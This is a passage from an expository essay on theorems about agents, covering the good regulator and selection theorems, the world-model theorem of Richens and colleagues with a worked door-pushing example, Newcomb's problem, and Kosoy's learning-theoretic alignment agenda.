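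Wentworth proved a version of the theorem in which "model" has something like its ordinary meaning. His regulator gets its information in two parts and must choose what to remember from the first before the second arrives. Similarly, a doctor might examine a patient on Monday and learn only on Tuesday which of many decisions she has to make. Her notes must keep everything from the examination that could matter to any of those decisions. If she also keeps the notes as short as possible, they must be equivalent to her probabilities for each condition the patient might have. But the proof requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels has enough memory that it could store more than the minimum.

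Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem is instead about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully. This is close to Sutton's view that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on who is looking at it.

### Selection theorems

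In *Selection Theorems*, also from 2021, Wentworth proposed a research programme to find more results of this kind. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent natural selection, training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. He wants to use such theorems to determine what form goals and world models take, for example whether a goal is always a single quantity to maximise.

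The best-known examples are the coherence theorems. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can spend three pennies and end up with the drink they started with. An agent with consistent preferences avoids such losses and, under further assumptions, acts as if maximising the expected value of one quantity, its utility. If competition removes agents that waste money, the survivors should behave this way.

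Each theorem of this kind covers only a small part of what an agent is. Wentworth gives the example of an agent with internal state, whose past can affect its preferences. For such an agent, the coherence argument leads to several utilities instead of one, and the agent only has to avoid choices that are worse by all of them. This result concerns the form of the agent's goals and has almost nothing to do with its world model or internal design.

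DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of Wentworth's post, expects selection theorems to still hold after any change of architecture or training method, and likens them to a limit on sorting. Ten items can be in 3,628,800 orders, and each comparison of two items has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish only about 2.1 million orders. Any program that sorts ten items by comparing them therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever chip or programming language it uses.

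The analogy also shows how such a theorem can be correct but not apply. A program that drops numbered cards into numbered slots makes no comparisons, so the limit doesn't apply to it. DragonGod has a similar worry about agents. The coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on the route the agent took, and rank every pair of options. People don't have such preferences, and a language model that has only learned to continue text may not be an agent in the relevant sense.

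### The world-model theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that agents are competent instead of rational, which is an improvement because an outsider can measure competence. They were responding to a view Rodney Brooks defended in 1991, long before his reply to Sutton, that the world is its own best model and an intelligent agent can therefore do without an internal one.

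The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to bring about some condition now, at the next step, or eventually. An observer can put these goals in a sequence or join sequences with "or", and the depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

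The agent is a policy, a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. It is competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of that depth or less

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\times P(\text{success of the best possible policy}).$$

With $\delta=0.2$, an agent must succeed 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time. A world model is a set of estimates of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, with errors that stay within some limit. Richens and colleagues prove that for any $n$ above 1, an observer can calculate such estimates from the policy alone. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition, its estimate satisfies

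$$\text{error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer needs only the agent's answers to questions about what it would do first, not access to its weights or training. For example, if the maintenance robot is competent and goes straight to the engineer, the repair can't have been much more likely to succeed than going to the engineer. Richens and colleagues constructed pairs of alternatives for which such a choice depends on just one transition probability.

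### Ten pushes at a door

Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7. The observer gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only choice is which button to press.

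| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Perfect robot presses | Robot with $\delta=0.5$ presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue | blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red | red |

The perfect robot switches from blue to red at $k=7$, and the observer divides 7 by the 10 pushes to get an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because the switch comes at 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Richens and colleagues use a second estimate, $(k-\tfrac12)/10$, for agents that rarely fail at goals with many trials. Here it would give 0.65.

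A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the button counts as one step and each push as two. At that depth, the theorem limits the error in the perfect robot's estimate to 0.145. The less reliable robot may press either button when the two chances are within a factor of two, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Its estimate would be off by at most 0.1, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.205.

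Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. With 1,000 pushes, the limit is 0.014 for a perfect robot and only 0.046 for one that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate. The policy of any agent that reliably does even moderately well at very long goals must therefore contain accurate probabilities.

This doesn't hold for rare events. If the door falls off its hinges once in 1,000 pushes, the bet "at most 0 times in ten" already has a 99% chance of winning. The perfect robot picks it as soon as it is offered, so the observer estimates the probability of an accident as zero. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this length without having learned that the accident is possible, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the theorem for safety.

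Simpler goals also work in place of the contrived-looking ones in the proof. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a door opens with probability 0.7 on each push, a perfect robot prefers "the door opens three times in a row" (0.34) to "the door stays shut on the next push" (0.30), but doesn't prefer four openings in a row (0.24). An observer who sees only these choices can conclude that the probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that don't randomise, the error with such goals shrinks as $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original limit.

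### Which agents the theorem covers

Few real agents meet the definition of competence, because it covers every goal up to a given depth and a single complete failure raises $\delta$ to 1. Richens and colleagues tested an agent that didn't meet it, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every level of training, but a simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell at about the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny. The method estimates one transition at a time, so it couldn't cover all the positions in chess.

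Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents that look only one step ahead are exempt. A robot that has to get the door open on its next move needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It will push whether the chances of success are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability.

Cifuentes extended the main result to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. He also extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. The theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent can achieve a goal without ever finding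 out that it has, and it must know the probabilities to choose well.

If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. This restriction matters in practice because trainers can reward only what some person or program observes. Cifuentes also warns that the extension may fail if the agent loses something by taking longer. In his proof, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, which would be impractical for a robot.

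Sutton's big world hypothesis raises a more basic difficulty. A world full of other agents that keep learning has no fixed transition probabilities that one agent could master. The theorem might still apply approximately to a stable part of the world, such as a warehouse or a programming language.

### Whether the agent uses the model

A giant table could list the right button for every goal. The observer could read the switching points from it as easily as from a robot that plans, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a model, and they say that whether the agent plans with it is a separate question. People commonly use the term "world model" even more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators, and even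 a plain policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

Interpretability researchers test for something stronger when they change a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Their methods can also find knowledge that an agent fails to act on, which a study of its choices would miss. But they have to adapt their tools to each network and need access to its internals. The method of Richens and colleagues can, in principle, be used on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

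It can also be adapted to recover false beliefs. Suppose the robot wrongly takes the door's probability of opening to be 0.9 and chooses well given that belief. It will switch buttons at 9, and the observer will recover 0.9. This requires the observer to assume that the robot has a world model and acts consistently on it, whereas the original theorem proved that the model exists.

These results don't help much in working out what an agent wants. Planning uses a goal and a world model to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal behind an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues use a policy and a goal to derive a world model. Because the observer supplies the goal, we can't use the theorem to learn what the robot would do without one. An AI of the kind Byrnes fears could have an excellent model of people and still not care about them.

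### What independence from training costs

A theorist who assumes less about how a system was made can conclude less about it:

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A regulator keeps outcomes as constant as possible, with no needless randomness | Its action is a fixed function of the state |
| An agent is competent at long goals in a fixed world | An observer can calculate the world's transition probabilities from its choices |
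| An agent stays competent when the environment itself changes | It has learned which things cause which |
| A known network trains by gradient descent on known data | Its weights follow a path that a researcher can compute |

In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved the result about changing environments. An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changing environment than to achieve new goals in a fixed one. If two lamps always light together, an agent can achieve any goal that involves them without knowing whether the first lamp powers the second. It does need to know this if someone might cut the wire between them.

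The central flow of Cohen and colleagues, a result about weights, must be derived again for a new update rule. The world-model theorem would still hold, but it can't be used to predict when in training a world model will form, how much data that will take, or which part of the network will hold it. It also doesn't explain why networks trained on different data learn roughly the same neighbourhoods, or help builders choose a learning rate.

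Richens and colleagues offer a simple theory of a very complicated mind. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are complex because the world is. Richens and colleagues agree that any general agent must learn a complicated world, and infer that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. They state one relation between such an agent's knowledge and the world without listing what the agent knows, and the relation holds whatever those details turn out to be.

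### From a constraint to a design

Built-in knowledge falls behind for several reasons, but only one of them, the time researchers lose by working on it, can count against a theorem that nobody builds into a system. More computation should even make the world-model theorem more useful, because as agents learn to manage longer goals, the possible error in its result shrinks and more agents come close to meeting its assumptions.

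Builders have started to treat the theorem as design advice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the proof as a reason to develop language models that simulate the environments in which agents work. But if every general agent must contain a world model, an agent that becomes general without a special component for this will contain one too. The theorem therefore can't show that designers have to add that component. Richens and colleagues do argue that explicit models have advantages, such as needing less data and being easier to inspect. We can test these claims about particular designs by checking whether the advantages last as computation grows. Sutton has little reason to object to world models themselves, since these are learned and his own proposed agent plans with what it has learned.

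Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, shows more clearly how a constraint differs from a design. In Newcomb's problem, a standard test case, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box. If it expects the player also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars, it leaves the closed box empty. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Under evidential decision theory, the player should take only the closed box, because players who do that usually find the million.

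A programmer could write either rule into an agent, and Sutton's essay doesn't settle whether this would go against his advice. Either rule would be far more general than a rule about pawns, and Sutton's own agents have a built-in decision rule, which is to maximise reward. But the two theories disagree mainly when something in the world predicts or copies the agent, and "multiple agents" is on Sutton's list of things to leave out. A hand-written rule would still be open to his practical objection that it might stop training from finding a better one.

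Theorists can also ask which rule training produces when nobody writes one in. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors describes a paper she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell that does this. The paper proves results about how simple reward-learning algorithms behave in problems like Newcomb's, where the reward depends on the agent's action probabilities as well as the action it takes. Wentworth agreed that this was a selection theorem.

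An invented case shows what such a result can look like. Suppose a learner takes only the closed box with probability $q$, and the predictor knows $q$ and fills the box with that same probability. The average rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

At every $q$, taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more. So if a learner compares the average rewards of its two actions and its behavior converges, it will end up taking both. It then earns about a thousand dollars a round, whereas always taking one box would have earned a million. Its behavior matches causal decision theory, although nobody programmed that theory into it.

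If the trainers instead start with many agents whose habits are fixed, let each play many rounds, and keep the ones that earn most, they will keep the agents that take one box. So a theorem about which decision theory an agent ends up with has to assume something about training, even though the theorem about world models does not. To predict how agents choose, theorists will need theories of learning as well as theories of competence.

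### Kosoy's agenda

Vanessa Kosoy works on both description and design. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, sets out a programme for basing AI alignment on a mathematical theory of learning agents.

Some of this work concerns agents whose world model gives a range of probabilities for an event. Suppose an agent knows only that a door opens with probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the door opens and a certain payment of 0.6. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the certain payment, because the bet might be worth only 0.5. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.65, would take the bet. Ranges suit an agent that is too small to model its world exactly, and Sutton also starts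 from the assumption that agents are limited in this way. The theorems are regret bounds, which limit how far a learner can fall short of the best policy. Like the world-model theorem, they apply to any system that meets their assumptions, even if its builders didn't know about them.

Kosoy also proposes Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol for building an AI that would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. It would build in a method for learning values rather than a list of what the user cares about, so it is closer to the meta-methods Sutton recommends than to Shannon's penalty for isolated pawns. But it would help only if developers used it, and they would want to know how much it reduces performance and whether that reduction grows with scale. Kosoy describes the protocol as hypothesised, so nobody can measure this yet. Progress may be slow, since a later update to the overview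 reports more open problems ready to be worked on than researchers to take them on.

A lasting loss of performance would not count against the protocol as much as it would against a chess program, because the protocol is meant to make an AI do what its user wants. Some developers might accept a weaker system to get this, but they would be less likely to if a competitor could sell a stronger one without the protocol.
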